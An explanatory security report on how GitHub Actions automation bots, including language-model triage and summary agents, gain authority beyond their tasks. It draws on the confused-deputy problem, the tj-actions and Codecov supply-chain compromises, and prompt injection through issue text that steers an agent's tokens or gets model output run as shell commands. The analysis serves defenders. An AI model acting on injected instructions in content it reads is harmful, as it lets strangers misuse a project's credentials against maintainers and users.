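# Why simple automation bots end up with the power to change and publish software, and how to assess them

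## What pipeline bots do and which credentials they use

Software projects use a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline to test, build and release software automatically when something happens in the project's repository, the shared store of its code and history. On GitHub, which hosts a great many projects, the pipeline can run on a service called GitHub Actions. The same service runs bots that do simpler tasks, such as labeling bug reports, checking titles or posting summaries. Because these bots run on the system that releases the software and use the same kinds of credentials, some of them have, or can gain, the power to change the code or publish a new version.

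### From a new issue to a posted comment

One kind of bot writes a one-sentence summary under each new issue. An issue is a post on the project's page, usually a bug report or a request, and on a public project strangers can normally open one. Ready-made templates exist for bots like this. Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source projects, reproduces a project description that contains a template with two parts. The first prompts a language model for a concise summary of the issue, and the second posts the answer as a comment.

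The summary bot's trigger is somebody opening an issue. When that happens, GitHub looks in a particular folder of the repository for workflows, each a single automation file, and starts those whose trigger matches. The summary bot's workflow contains one job, which GitHub runs on a machine called a runner. This is normally a virtual machine that GitHub sets up fresh, although a project can supply its own machine. The job consists of steps, which the runner executes in order. Each step is either a script in the workflow file or an "action", a reusable piece of code that often comes from somebody outside the project.

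Before a job's first step, GitHub creates a temporary credential called the job token, which appears in workflow files as GITHUB_TOKEN. GitHub limits the token to the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. The workflow file can list the token's permissions, which are the actions a program may take directly with it. Each permission gives read or write access to one kind of resource.

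The first step copies the issue's title and body into a prompt, next to the maintainer's request for a summary, and sends the whole text to the model. The second step takes the sentence that comes back, presents the job token to GitHub and posts the comment. Then the job ends. The new comment does not set off another round of automation, because GitHub starts no new workflow for events that a job token causes. (There are two exceptions, both for events whose purpose is to start a workflow on request.)

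The two steps share one token. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) notes that a maintainer can set permissions for a workflow or a job but not for a single step, so every step can use all of the job's permissions. In the summary bot, only the second step needs to post, but the first step, which may well be a stranger's code, could post too.

### The other credentials a job may meet

The model's provider usually requires its own credential, and the job token often doesn't work there. Projects store these credentials as secrets, which are API keys, passwords and tokens that GitHub holds and passes to workflows. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it. A secret may belong to one repository, to a deployment environment within it (such as production), or to an organization, which can share it among many repositories.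 Deleting a secret from GitHub does not cancel the credential inside it. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the setup guide for running the company's coding agent in workflows, tells users who remove the bot to delete the API key at Anthropic as well, since it otherwise stays valid.

A personal access token is a long-lived credential that acts with the rights of a person or a bot account, often across several repositories. It is frequently one of the stored secrets. Maintainers previously had to create one to use Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, in a workflow. On July 2, 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that the job token would suffice, and gave the risks of managing long-lived tokens as the reason to switch. A summary bot from that spring could therefore have had a personal access token only to reach its model. The older template in the catalog relied on GitHub Models, which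 GitHub (2026) retired on July 30, so it no longer works as written and its users need another model and another credential.

A bot can also get its access through a GitHub App, a program that acts under its own name with permissions the repository's owner grants when installing it. The job token is technically a credential of this kind, since GitHub installs its own app when a project turns Actions on. Outside apps can have much more access. Anthropic's action uses three of the Claude GitHub App's permissions, which let it read and write code, issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The owner who installs the app has to grant thirteen, eight of them with write access, including write access to workflow files, because Anthropic's other products share the app and GitHub does not let an owner accept only some of the permissions. A project that wants only the three can create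 a custom app instead.

Short-lived identity tokens, which follow a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC), replace some stored secrets. In the older arrangement described in GitHub's *OpenID Connect*, a workflow that deploys software to a cloud provider logs in on every run with a password or token stored in GitHub. With OIDC, GitHub issues the job an identity token that states where the job comes from; GitHub's example names the repository and branch. If the project has configured the provider to trust these tokens, the provider checks the token and returns an access token that works for a single job.

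To request an identity token, a job needs the permission "id-token: write". Despite its name, this permission alone doesn't let the job change anything in the repository. Its effect depends on what the job can get in exchange for the token. Anthropic's guide describes a bot that writes a daily report on commits (saved changes to the code) and open issues, with permission to read both. The bot also has "id-token: write", which the action needs to authenticate through the Claude GitHub App. Someone who checks only the job token's access to the code and issues will see two read permissions and miss the app.

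The last type is publishing credentials, which can release a package or extension to its users. For a JavaScript library, this may be a token for npm, the registry from which developers install such libraries. GitHub treats the token like any other stored secret, so workflows other than the release workflow may also use it. In March 2025, an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a popular action that only lists the files a change touches. When the altered code ran inside other projects' jobs, it copied credentials from the runner's memory into the workflow logs. Moazen and colleagues report that these included npm tokens and give an estimate of 23,000 affected repositories.

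Jobs can also pass files to one another through a shared cache. A fresh runner has none of the libraries that a build needs, and downloading them every time is slow, so the cache keeps a copy for later jobs to reuse. A file that one job saves may therefore end up in another job with stronger credentials. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case in which a cache connected an issue-reading bot to a release workflow.

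### Reading, writing and publishing

We can sort a bot's actions into three levels: reading, writing to the repository, and publishing to users. A bot reads when it fetches code, issues or settings, and writes when it changes something in the repository. It publishes when it delivers something that people outside the project will install or run.

The middle level, write access, covers a very wide range of risk. Moazen and colleagues list 16 kinds of resource that the job token can cover and rate what an attacker could do with each on a public repository. They rate write access to issues "low", where the risk is spam and social engineering, and write access to contents, which means the code itself, "critical", because it allows a backdoor. They rate write access to packages "high". A job token with that permission can publish or replace a package, so even the temporary credential reaches the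 third level if the workflow file allows it.

The summary bot sits at the bottom of the middle level. Nearly all of its work is reading, but it needs the "issues: write" permission to post its sentence. A bot without a language model would need it too. For example, GitHub has a tutorial for a bot that posts a fixed message whenever somebody adds the label "help wanted", and that bot needs the same permission. The list has no narrower permission for comments alone, and "issues: write" also lets a job add labels and create issues.

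A bot doesn't need write permission if its output can go somewhere less visible. Anthropic's daily report goes to the run log, where few people will look. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a feature for bots built on language models, instead splits the work between two jobs. The model runs with read permissions only and requests a comment or a new issue in a structured form. A separate job, which still needs write permission, then carries out the request. Microsoft Research's *Safe Agentic Automation* shows a bot with this design that reads each new issue and asks for details if the text is unclear.

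### Scripts and language models

The "help wanted" bot is a fixed script. One line of code compares the new label with a given word, and if they match, the bot posts the same message regardless of the issue's content.

*Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a bot from the kubestellar/console project that also has "issues: write" and a very small task. When somebody assigns an issue to GitHub's coding agent, the bot adds a label or two. Its conditions are written in English, as instructions for a model to act only if the assignee is the coding agent and a certain label is present. A script could have tested both conditions in a line of code, but here a model reads the situation and decides. The configuration does cap the number of labels at three.

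Such a file is an agentic workflow, one in which a language model reads repository content and can use tools or drive later steps. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) calls the sorting of new issues the "hello world" of the genre, after the first program that beginners write. The summary bot only just qualifies, because its model returns text and has no tools. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions, most of them from the AI category of GitHub's marketplace, and classed 572 as using a model in roughly this limited way. Another 160 were agents proper, with the ability to edit files, run commands or call GitHub directly. (The remaining 301 used no language model at all.)

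Either a text-only model call or an agent can handle the same small task. GitHub's example for Copilot CLI uses an agent to summarize a commit, and GitHub warns that calling the agent directly from a workflow step gives it broad access to the workflow's environment.

Prompt injection means placing text in material a language model reads so that the model treats the text as instructions. It can work because the model receives the maintainer's request and the stranger's issue as a single run of text. A stranger could write an issue that includes instructions for the summary bot's model, and the bot's comment would then contain whatever the stranger asked for.

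If a model only returns text and the next step only posts that text, the harm may be limited to a misleading comment. An agent with tools and a token can do more, as Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found in *GitInject* when they ran such attacks on live workflows.

### How many projects run such bots

Isbarov and colleagues also report that in September 2026 GitHub's code search returned about 30,300 workflow files that reference Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that reference OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that reference Google's Gemini CLI Action. One repository can contain several of these files, and some may belong to workflows that nobody runs any more. The counts also don't measure risk, because a bot that writes a report to a log counts the same as one that pushes code.

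Counts of this kind also miss many agentic workflows, because the code search looks for a vendor's dedicated action and a shrinking share of new workflows use one. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched the workflow histories of about 197,000 repositories, all with at least 300 commits and some activity in the past year. They found coding agents in 6,345 of them, or roughly 3%, and 4,598 of those still had an agent at the latest snapshot. The share of newly detected agentic workflows that used a dedicated action fell from 73.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Projects had moved toward command-line tools and GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system behind the kubestellar bot, in which a maintainer writes instructions in prose and a compiler produces the workflow file. Khelifi and colleagues found 4,533 GitHub Agentic Workflows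 files in 1,528 repositories.

Ogenrwot and colleagues inferred the tasks of the 9,265 agentic workflows in their latest snapshot. The most common were reviewing proposed changes (38.4%) and triage, or sorting incoming issues (34.4%). Only 5.7% had the task of implementing changes.

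## Why a bot's task does not limit its authority

What a bot can do depends on its credentials and on who influences their use, while its task only describes what the maintainer wants it to do. Because few agentic workflows have the task of changing code, a maintainer who judges bots by their tasks might worry about those few and ignore the bots that sort issues. The standard example in computer security of a program with more authority than its task requires is decades old and involves a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run.

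### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file for its debugging output.

Tymshare's programmers also wanted to know which features of the language people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let it write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own directory. The license covered every file in the directory, including BILL, the company's billing records.

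Then a customer learned the name of the billing file and typed it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file for writing because the compiler had the license. The compiler wrote its output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Every access check passed. The customer was allowed to run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. The customer had no right to change the billing records, but the operating system allowed the write based on the compiler's license alone.

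Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with proper access might want a file there. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and the programmers would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

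According to Hardy, the output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when they added the license. Someone who reviewed only the code would have seen no change. Similarly, when a maintainer adds a permission to a workflow job for a new step, the job's older steps gain it too, and one of them may become dangerous even though nobody edited it.

### Two sources of authority

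The compiler had authority from two parties. Tymshare gave it a license, and a customer who ran it gave it the customer's own rights. The programmers meant it to use the license for the statistics and the customer's rights for the debugging output, but the compiler had no way to specify which authority to use. It could only give the operating system a file name, which is text that anybody can type and carries no right to the file. The operating system therefore used whatever rights the compiler held to open the file.

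*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Someone who walks through on another person's errand never has to decide whose right of entry to use.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a term now used for any program that one party leads to misuse authority it received from another. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines the term with four conditions, all met in the case of the overwritten billing file: the user lacks a certain privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege because of that request.

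Writing the statistics also meets the four conditions. The customer had no right to write to STAT, but the compiler did, and it wrote there because the customer ran it, as Tymshare wanted. The conditions therefore cover every deputy that does something its user could not do alone, including the useful ones. The billing case was a misuse because, as Miller and colleagues put it, the compiler exercised its authority for the wrong purpose. The conditions are still a good guide to where to look, since a bot that labels strangers' issues meets them every time it runs.

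### Permission and authority

So far, this report has used "authority" loosely to mean a program's rights. The literature on capabilities, the remedy Hardy came to favor, uses the word more strictly. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro define permissions as the actions a program may perform on objects it can access directly, and authority as all the effects it may cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

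*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) illustrates the difference between permission and authority with two programs, Alice and Bob, and the file that lists a Unix system's user accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob does not, but Bob has permission to send messages to Alice, and Alice writes whatever text Bob requests. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file. A list of the file's permissions would not include Bob, because Bob's authority comes partly from Alice's behavior.

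To find a program's authority, we have to follow every chain of influence that starts from it and see what it can reach. Some chains involve changing permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) considers whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. We should check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. A bot that can edit workflow files poses the same problem, because those files set the permissions of later jobs. Other chains run through shared storage, such as the cache in the Cline incident.

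Nobody can calculate authority exactly in general, since it depends on what programs will do. Miller compares several approximations. An approximation is safe, in Miller's sense, if it never misses access that a program could in fact obtain. (The analysis leaves out hidden channels, such as signals sent through timing.)

| What the assessor works out | What it takes into account | Difficulty | Safe? |
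|---|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | Direct access as it stands | Trivial | No |
| Exact eventual authority | Permissions and the actual behavior of every program on the path | Intractable | Yes |
| Upper bound from connections alone | Permissions, on the assumption that every program is hostile | Easy | Yes, but it rejects many acceptable designs |
| Upper bound that includes some behavior | Permissions and the behavior of programs the assessor understands | Feasible | Yes, with fewer false alarms |

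A maintainer who checks only the permissions in a workflow file is using the first row, the only unsafe one. The last row is the most useful, but it requires programs whose behavior somebody can predict. The "help wanted" script meets this requirement because an assessor can read it and rule out any other behavior. A language-model agent's behavior can't be predicted this way, so an assessor should place it in the third row and assume that it may do anything its tools and credentials allow.

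### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder also gave the principle of least privilege its classic wording, as one of eight design principles. They wrote that a program or user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reasons are that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when a question of misuse arises. They present all eight principles as warnings and treat a violation as a symptom that calls for a closer look.

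The home files license clearly violates least privilege, since the compiler needed to write to one file but could write to a whole directory. If Tymshare had limited it to STAT, the billing records would have survived. But a customer could still have named STAT as the destination for debugging output and destroyed the statistics. Least privilege can't prevent this, because the compiler needs to write to STAT. Hardy warns anyone trying another solution that STAT needs protection too. Similarly, a maintainer can limit a triage bot to "issues: write", but a stranger may still be able to get the bot to misuse that permission.

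Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant least permission or least authority by "least privilege", and they consider the difference enormous. A bot with minimal permissions can still have a great deal of authority if a more powerful job trusts its output.

The minimum authority a task requires also depends on how the program is designed. Miller and Shapiro compare two ways to copy a file on Unix. The program cp receives two file names as text and opens the files itself. Because the user might name any file, cp needs all of the user's authority over files. The program cat can do the same copying with files that the user's shell (the program that interprets typed commands) has already opened, so it only needs to read one file and write the other.

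A triage bot on GitHub, like cp, has more authority than its task requires. It receives an issue number and a token whose "issues: write" permission covers every issue in the repository, although the bot only needs to label the new one.

### Hardy's remedy

Tymshare first tried a smaller repair, a system call (a request from a program to the operating system) that let the compiler "switch hats" and state which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open BILL under the customer's authority would then correctly fail. But Hardy reports that some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and that Tymshare had other kinds of authority besides access to files. It was not obvious how to extend the repair to these cases.

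Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. A capability therefore both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. In Hardy's design, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for STAT, and a customer who wants debugging output passes it a capability for the output file. The compiler uses the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output, and never handles a file name.

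The attack now fails because the customer has no capability for BILL to pass to the compiler, and the compiler doesn't have one either. STAT is safe for the same reason. Nobody has to keep a list of forbidden names, and adding files to SYSX doesn't require changing the compiler.

### Objections to capabilities

According to Hardy, his group's capability systems were smaller than comparable ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. The group had at first feared that capabilities would fill most of a system's storage.

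Miller, Yee and Shapiro answer three further objections. One is that capabilities only rearrange the information in ordinary access lists. In a table with programs as rows and resources as columns, an access list is a column and a program's capabilities are a row. They reply that the table shows rights at only one moment and omits both the rules for transferring them and the way a program refers to a resource. With access lists, a program names a resource separately from the permission to use it, which is how the customer was able to reach the billing file. *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) later proved in a formal model that the two systems are fundamentally different.

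Another objection is that nobody can confine capabilities if programs can pass them on. In 1984, the security researcher W. E. Boebert described an attack in which a program with low clearance writes a capability into shared memory, and a program with high clearance picks it up and uses it to leak secrets to the lower clearance level. But most capability systems treat data and capabilities differently, so permission to write data into the memory does not include permission to leave a capability there. Also, a program can only pass a capability to a program it can already reach.

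Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert's attack works if a system can't tell a capability from ordinary data, although designers of such systems have found ways around it. This matters for pipelines because job tokens and publishing credentials are ordinary strings of characters. Code that can read one can copy it wherever it can write text, as the altered tj-actions code did when it put credentials into workflow logs. Because a pipeline token can leak this way and usually covers far more than one resource, it is a poor substitute for a capability.

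The last of the three claims is that nobody can take a capability back, but David Redell described a way to do so in 1974. The owner hands out a capability for an intermediary that forwards requests to the resource, instead of one for the resource itself, and keeps a switch that stops the forwarding. This works, but it makes auditing harder. Miller and Shapiro point out that a security officer who lists everyone with permission to use the resource will find the intermediary but miss the people who use the resource through it.

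A more serious limit is that capabilities cannot prevent every confused-deputy attack, as Rajani and colleagues showed. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) explains two kinds that capabilities cannot prevent. In one, the outsider controls a value that the deputy writes to a protected place. In the other, the outsider controls a condition that decides which protected write occurs. Hardy's repaired compiler still has a weakness of the first kind. Its statistics depend on the programs that customers submit, so a customer could distort them by repeatedly compiling strange programs, even though the compiler would use the right capability every time.

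Rajani and colleagues propose tracking provenance, which means recording who influenced each value. The full version also records who influenced the conditions that led to a write. Before the write, the system checks all those parties against the target's owner.

### A triage bot as a confused deputy

Suppose a stranger opens an issue on a public project, and a language-model agent reads it and uses the job token to apply labels, which the stranger has no right to do. If the text of the issue leads the agent to misuse the token, GitHub will allow the request because the token is valid and has sufficient permission. So far this matches Hardy's case, in which an outsider gets to use the owner's rights and every check passes.

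The two cases differ in what the outsider controls. Hardy's compiler let customers choose the output file, as its programmers intended, and the customer chose one. The customer could not make the compiler delete a directory or send the billing records to a competitor, because it contained no code for that. The triage bot's maintainer intends the issue only as material to sort, but a prompt injection turns part of it into instructions. The stranger may then influence which tool the bot uses, what it uses the tool on, and what content it supplies.

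David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that this difference is fundamental. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with queries that keep commands and data apart, so the database never executes the data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

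Capabilities would still help a great deal. If GitHub could issue a capability to add one of five labels to one particular issue, a bot with only that capability could not affect the code, other issues or a release, even if a stranger completely misled the model. The limit would not depend on the model's judgment, because the bot would lack the means to do more.

Within the limit, the stranger could still influence which label the bot applied. The risk is greater if the bot holds several capabilities. If it can read a private repository for background and post public comments, an injected instruction might lead it to copy private material into a comment, even though each capability would be valid for the resource it named. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) makes the related point that capabilities deal with the classical case of a single request, whereas a program that works through many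 steps may hold several unrelated authorities at once.

I think the most important question is which part of the system matches each authority to its purpose. Miller and colleagues say that a deputy must keep each authority tied to its purpose, and that capabilities make this possible but don't guarantee it. Hardy's repaired compiler does the matching in fixed code, which nothing a customer types can change. The triage bot leaves the matching to the model, whose input includes the stranger's text.

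David C cites a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes limiting an agent that acts on behalf of a chain of people or programs to the rights they all share. Full provenance tracking would probably result in the same limits, since any part of a prompt may influence any part of the answer.

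Taken literally, though, the rule would stop the triage bot from working. Strangers can't apply labels, so a bot that has read a stranger's issue couldn't either. A maintainer who wants the bot has to make an exception and decide which of the project's powers a stranger may influence. A wrong label is tolerable and easy to correct, but a wrong release may reach users before anybody notices. Ordinary code then has to keep the bot within the exception, for example with a fixed list of labels or a design that separates reading from writing. David C adds that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

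## How small jobs come to hold powerful credentials

A job can also gain authority without anybody deciding to grant it. The authority may come from the steps that run beside it, the environment, its trigger, a token stored to solve another problem, or a copied file. All five routes have documented cases. Three come from one attack, which began in late 2024 and became public in March 2025, when an attacker altered the action tj-actions/changed-files.

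### Steps share their job's rights

The action changed-files only lists the files that a change touches, so that a project can run a check on just those files.

Moazen and colleagues show how such a helper gains extra rights, using a workflow adapted from activeadmin, a framework for building administration pages. One job in the workflow checks the formatting of text files in three steps. The first step needs read access to the code so it can fetch it. The second, changed-files, needs read access to pull requests so it can pick out the text files that a pull request alters. The third, a style checker, needs write access so it can post its findings on the pull request.

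The maintainer in this example follows GitHub's advice and gives the job only the access its steps require, which is read access to the code and write access to pull requests. Since permissions apply to the whole job, changed-files also gets the write access that only the style checker needs. Anyone who controlled the code of changed-files could then approve, edit or close a pull request. The maintainer never chose to trust changed-files with this access, and reading the permissions line by line would not reveal a mistake.

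A maintainer could limit each step's permissions by putting it in a separate job, but jobs run on separate machines, so the workflow would have to pass files and results between them explicitly. Giving each step its own narrower token would not help, because the runner still makes the job token available to every step. Many maintainers also don't choose permissions at all. The original activeadmin workflow, for example, has no permissions block, so its jobs receive the repository's default, which can include write access to most kinds of resource.

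The March 2025 attack exploited this sharing. Projects usually refer to an action by a version tag such as v39, a label that the action's owner can move from one saved version of the code to another. The attacker moved the tags of changed-files to an altered version, so workflows that used those tags ran it even though nobody had edited the workflows. The altered code copied credentials from the runner's memory into the log, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

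CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists access keys, personal access tokens, npm tokens and private encryption keys among the secrets at risk. The action's task, listing changed files, requires none of these. It could access them because something else in the same job used them, or because a maintainer had made them available to the job in case they were needed.

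Gil, Hahami and colleagues found in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* that the attacker first tried this on a single target, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. On March 7, a Coinbase maintainer had added a workflow to agentkit, an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents act on blockchains. The workflow used changed-files, and its file name, changelog.yml, suggests that it dealt with the project's list of changes. Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an earlier version of the same investigation, reports that the workflow ran with write access to every kind of resource in the repository.

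On March 14, the workflow ran a version of changed-files that the attacker had prepared for it, giving the attacker a token with write access to agentkit. An outside researcher warned Coinbase, and a Coinbase maintainer removed the workflow 87 minutes after the run. Coinbase told the investigators that the attack had damaged neither agentkit nor any other Coinbase asset. Twenty minutes after the removal, the attacker moved all the tags of changed-files, which exposed everyone else who used them.

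The harm was much smaller than the estimate of 23,000 affected repositories suggests, because that figure counts repositories that use the action, whether or not they leaked secrets. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that the security company Endor Labs, which looked for actual leaks, found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action during the 22 hours it examined. SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed* reports that 218 of the repositories that depend on the action leaked secrets, most of them job tokens.

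A leaked job token is of little use once the run ends. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told SC Media UK that attackers would have had to use the tokens while the workflows were running, and that there was no sign of this in the wider attack. But some repositories also leaked credentials for npm, Docker and Amazon's cloud, and SC Media's *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought* notes that these do not expire as quickly. The changed-files maintainers told users to check their logs and replace any secret they found there.

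### Programs read secrets from their environment

Environment variables are named values that a computer passes to the programs it starts. They are a convenient way to give a program a password or key, because nobody has to write the credential into the program. But every program started in the same environment receives the same values.

Codecov reports how much of a project's code is run by its tests. In 2021, its customers' pipelines used a script called the Bash Uploader that gathered coverage reports and sent them to Codecov. Codecov's ready-made components for GitHub and two other pipeline services also ran the script. It did not need a customer's cloud password or package registry token, but many pipelines build, test and deploy in one environment, where the script could read those credentials.

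Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) reports that an attacker repeatedly altered the Bash Uploader script, starting on January 31, 2021. The altered version sent the pipeline's environment variables and repository address to an outside server. Codecov identified 108 separate periods, up to April 1, in which customers could have received this version. It warned them that the attacker might have obtained every credential the script could access, along with any services, stored data and code that those credentials opened.

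So the uploader's authority depended on what else each customer's pipeline held, and Codecov could not have determined it by inspecting the script. Codecov later confirmed the theft when it obtained a partial set of the stolen variables. It also had evidence of how the attacker might have used them, and it gave the affected customers the details.

The attacker had entered through a small job at Codecov itself, which packaged the self-hosted edition of its product as a Docker image, a file containing a program and everything it needs to run. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), a key to the company's cloud storage remained in an intermediate layer of the image, where anyone who downloaded the image could extract it. The same key could change the uploader script that Codecov delivered to customers, so the job had exposed what was in effect a publishing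 credential for a different product.

Nobody at Codecov noticed for two months that someone had altered its script. A customer then reported that the script's checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, didn't match the one on GitHub. Codecov had always offered this check but admitted that it had not documented it properly. Among its wider lessons, Codecov says it is still very hard to find out when a key was created, where it is used and how to cancel it. A company that doesn't know where a key is used can't tell which of its jobs could expose it.

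On GitHub, a workflow file can set environment variables for the whole workflow, one job or one step. Setting a credential at the top saves repetition, but it also passes the credential to every step of every job. If Codecov's customers had given their other credentials only to the steps that needed them, the altered uploader would not have received them as environment variables.

This precaution would not have stopped the attack on changed-files, because the altered action read the runner's memory instead of its own variables. To protect a credential from code like that, a maintainer has to keep it out of the job and move the step that needs it to a separate job on a fresh machine.

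### A trigger can run outsiders' work with the project's rights

An outsider who wants to change a public project usually copies the repository, edits the copy and opens a pull request. The pipeline often builds and tests the proposed change before any maintainer has read it, so it runs a stranger's code. GitHub therefore normally withholds the project's secrets from workflows that run on these pull requests.

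It also offers the pull_request_target trigger, which makes the secrets available even when the pull request comes from an outsider. This is useful for a bot that labels or comments on outsiders' pull requests, because the bot needs the project's rights but does not need to run the proposed code. The trigger is dangerous when a workflow that uses it also runs something the pull request supplies.

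Gil and colleagues traced the start of the attack on changed-files to a workflow of this kind in SpotBugs, a tool that looks for errors in Java programs. The workflow was in sonar-findbugs, one of the project's secondary repositories. It used the trigger and ran a build script from the repository. On November 28, 2024, a SpotBugs maintainer had trouble with part of the pipeline and changed the workflow to use their personal access token. Eight days later, the attacker opened a pull request that altered the build script. The workflow ran the altered script, and the attacker obtained the token.

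The boundary here is between proposing a change and having the project run it with the project's credentials. Anyone may open a pull request, and a maintainer would normally read the change before accepting it. In this case the attacker didn't need anyone to accept the change, because having the project run it with those credentials was enough.

Hardy's compiler ran its own code, and the customer controlled only the name of a file. In sonar-findbugs, the outsider controlled part of the program that ran with the maintainer's token, and so could rewrite the deputy's instructions without having to confuse it.

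The harm also depended on two separate choices, the trigger and the token. A trigger that exposes secrets does less damage in a workflow without valuable secrets, and a personal token is safer in a workflow that only maintainers can start. A reviewer looking only at the November 28 change would have seen a maintainer replace one credential with another to fix a fault. To recognize the risk, the reviewer would also have had to look at the trigger and the build script.

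Even a workflow that never runs the proposed code can have this problem. A bot might only check whether a pull request's title follows the project's naming rules, but if the workflow inserts that title directly into a script, a stranger who writes the title is writing part of the script. The short input and simple check give little protection.

### A personal token replaces the job token

The job token normally cannot start further workflows, so when a bot uses it to open a pull request for a library update, the project's tests may not start. A personal access token solves this, but it also removes the job token's limits on reach and lifetime, which the maintainer may have had no reason to give up.

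The SpotBugs maintainer's token was convenient but risky to lose, because it worked in the main SpotBugs repository as well as in sonar-findbugs and was still valid three months after the theft. On March 11, 2025, the attacker used it to invite a disposable account into the main repository. Two minutes later, that account added a workflow that collected all the repository's secrets. The workflow's branch existed for only about a second, but that was long enough for GitHub to start the run.

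Those secrets included another person's token. It belonged to a developer who helped maintain both SpotBugs and reviewdog, a set of code review tools, and the investigators estimate it gave access to repositories in both projects. The attacker used it to move a version tag of the action reviewdog/action-setup to malicious code. The tag pointed to that code for less than two hours.

During the attack, a workflow in the changed-files repository ran that code through a related helper, tj-actions/eslint-changed-files, which depended on reviewdog's action. The malicious code took a personal access token belonging to the project's bot account, tj-bot-actions. The token had write access to changed-files, so the attacker could move the tags that Coinbase and thousands of other projects relied on.

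Three personal tokens connected three projects that had no common owner. The first token's long life mattered as much as the access it gave. A job token stolen from sonar-findbugs in December would have expired when the job finished, and it could not have invited anybody to the main SpotBugs repository. Gil and colleagues hypothesize that the attacker may have spent the three months watching for a valuable project to start using changed-files.

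A later investigation found that the attacker had used the stolen token, but early reports had suspected reviewdog's invitation system. Reviewdog automatically invited contributors to a team with write access to its actions, and StepSecurity, a security company, put the team at 118 members. The system was still a similar risk, because the number of accounts that could change the actions grew with each contributor, without a maintainer having to approve each person's access.

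The maintainers of changed-files confirmed that the stolen credential was a personal access token stored as a GitHub Actions secret. They revoked it and said that no project in their organization would use such tokens again, in a statement quoted in *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2025). Many projects could not follow this rule at once, because they would first need another way to do whatever the token was for. But the rule removes the need to judge which personal tokens are safe, which is hard when a token's reach depends on everything else its owner can access.

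### Copies keep a template's flaws

People can set up the summary bot, for example, without designing it themselves, because GitHub's official workflow templates include one for it. The template's job token can read the code, call a model and write to issues, which is close to the minimum the task requires.

The flaw was in the step that posted the comment. Wang and colleagues explain that GitHub inserted the model's answer into a shell command before the shell read the command, so the shell could not reliably separate the comment from the rest of the command. A stranger could write an issue that influenced the model's answer, and part of that answer could run as a command on the runner.

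The model in this template has no tools, which would normally limit the harm to a misleading comment. The flaw removed that protection by allowing text meant for display to be executed as instructions, in a step that a maintainer would probably consider harmless.

Wang and colleagues describe a vulnerability, not a known attack. With the permissions in the template, a stranger could have used the job token to post, edit or label issues, which Moazen and colleagues class as a low risk. Commands run on the runner may give a stranger more access if a project has added secrets to the job or if a more privileged job reuses a shared cache.

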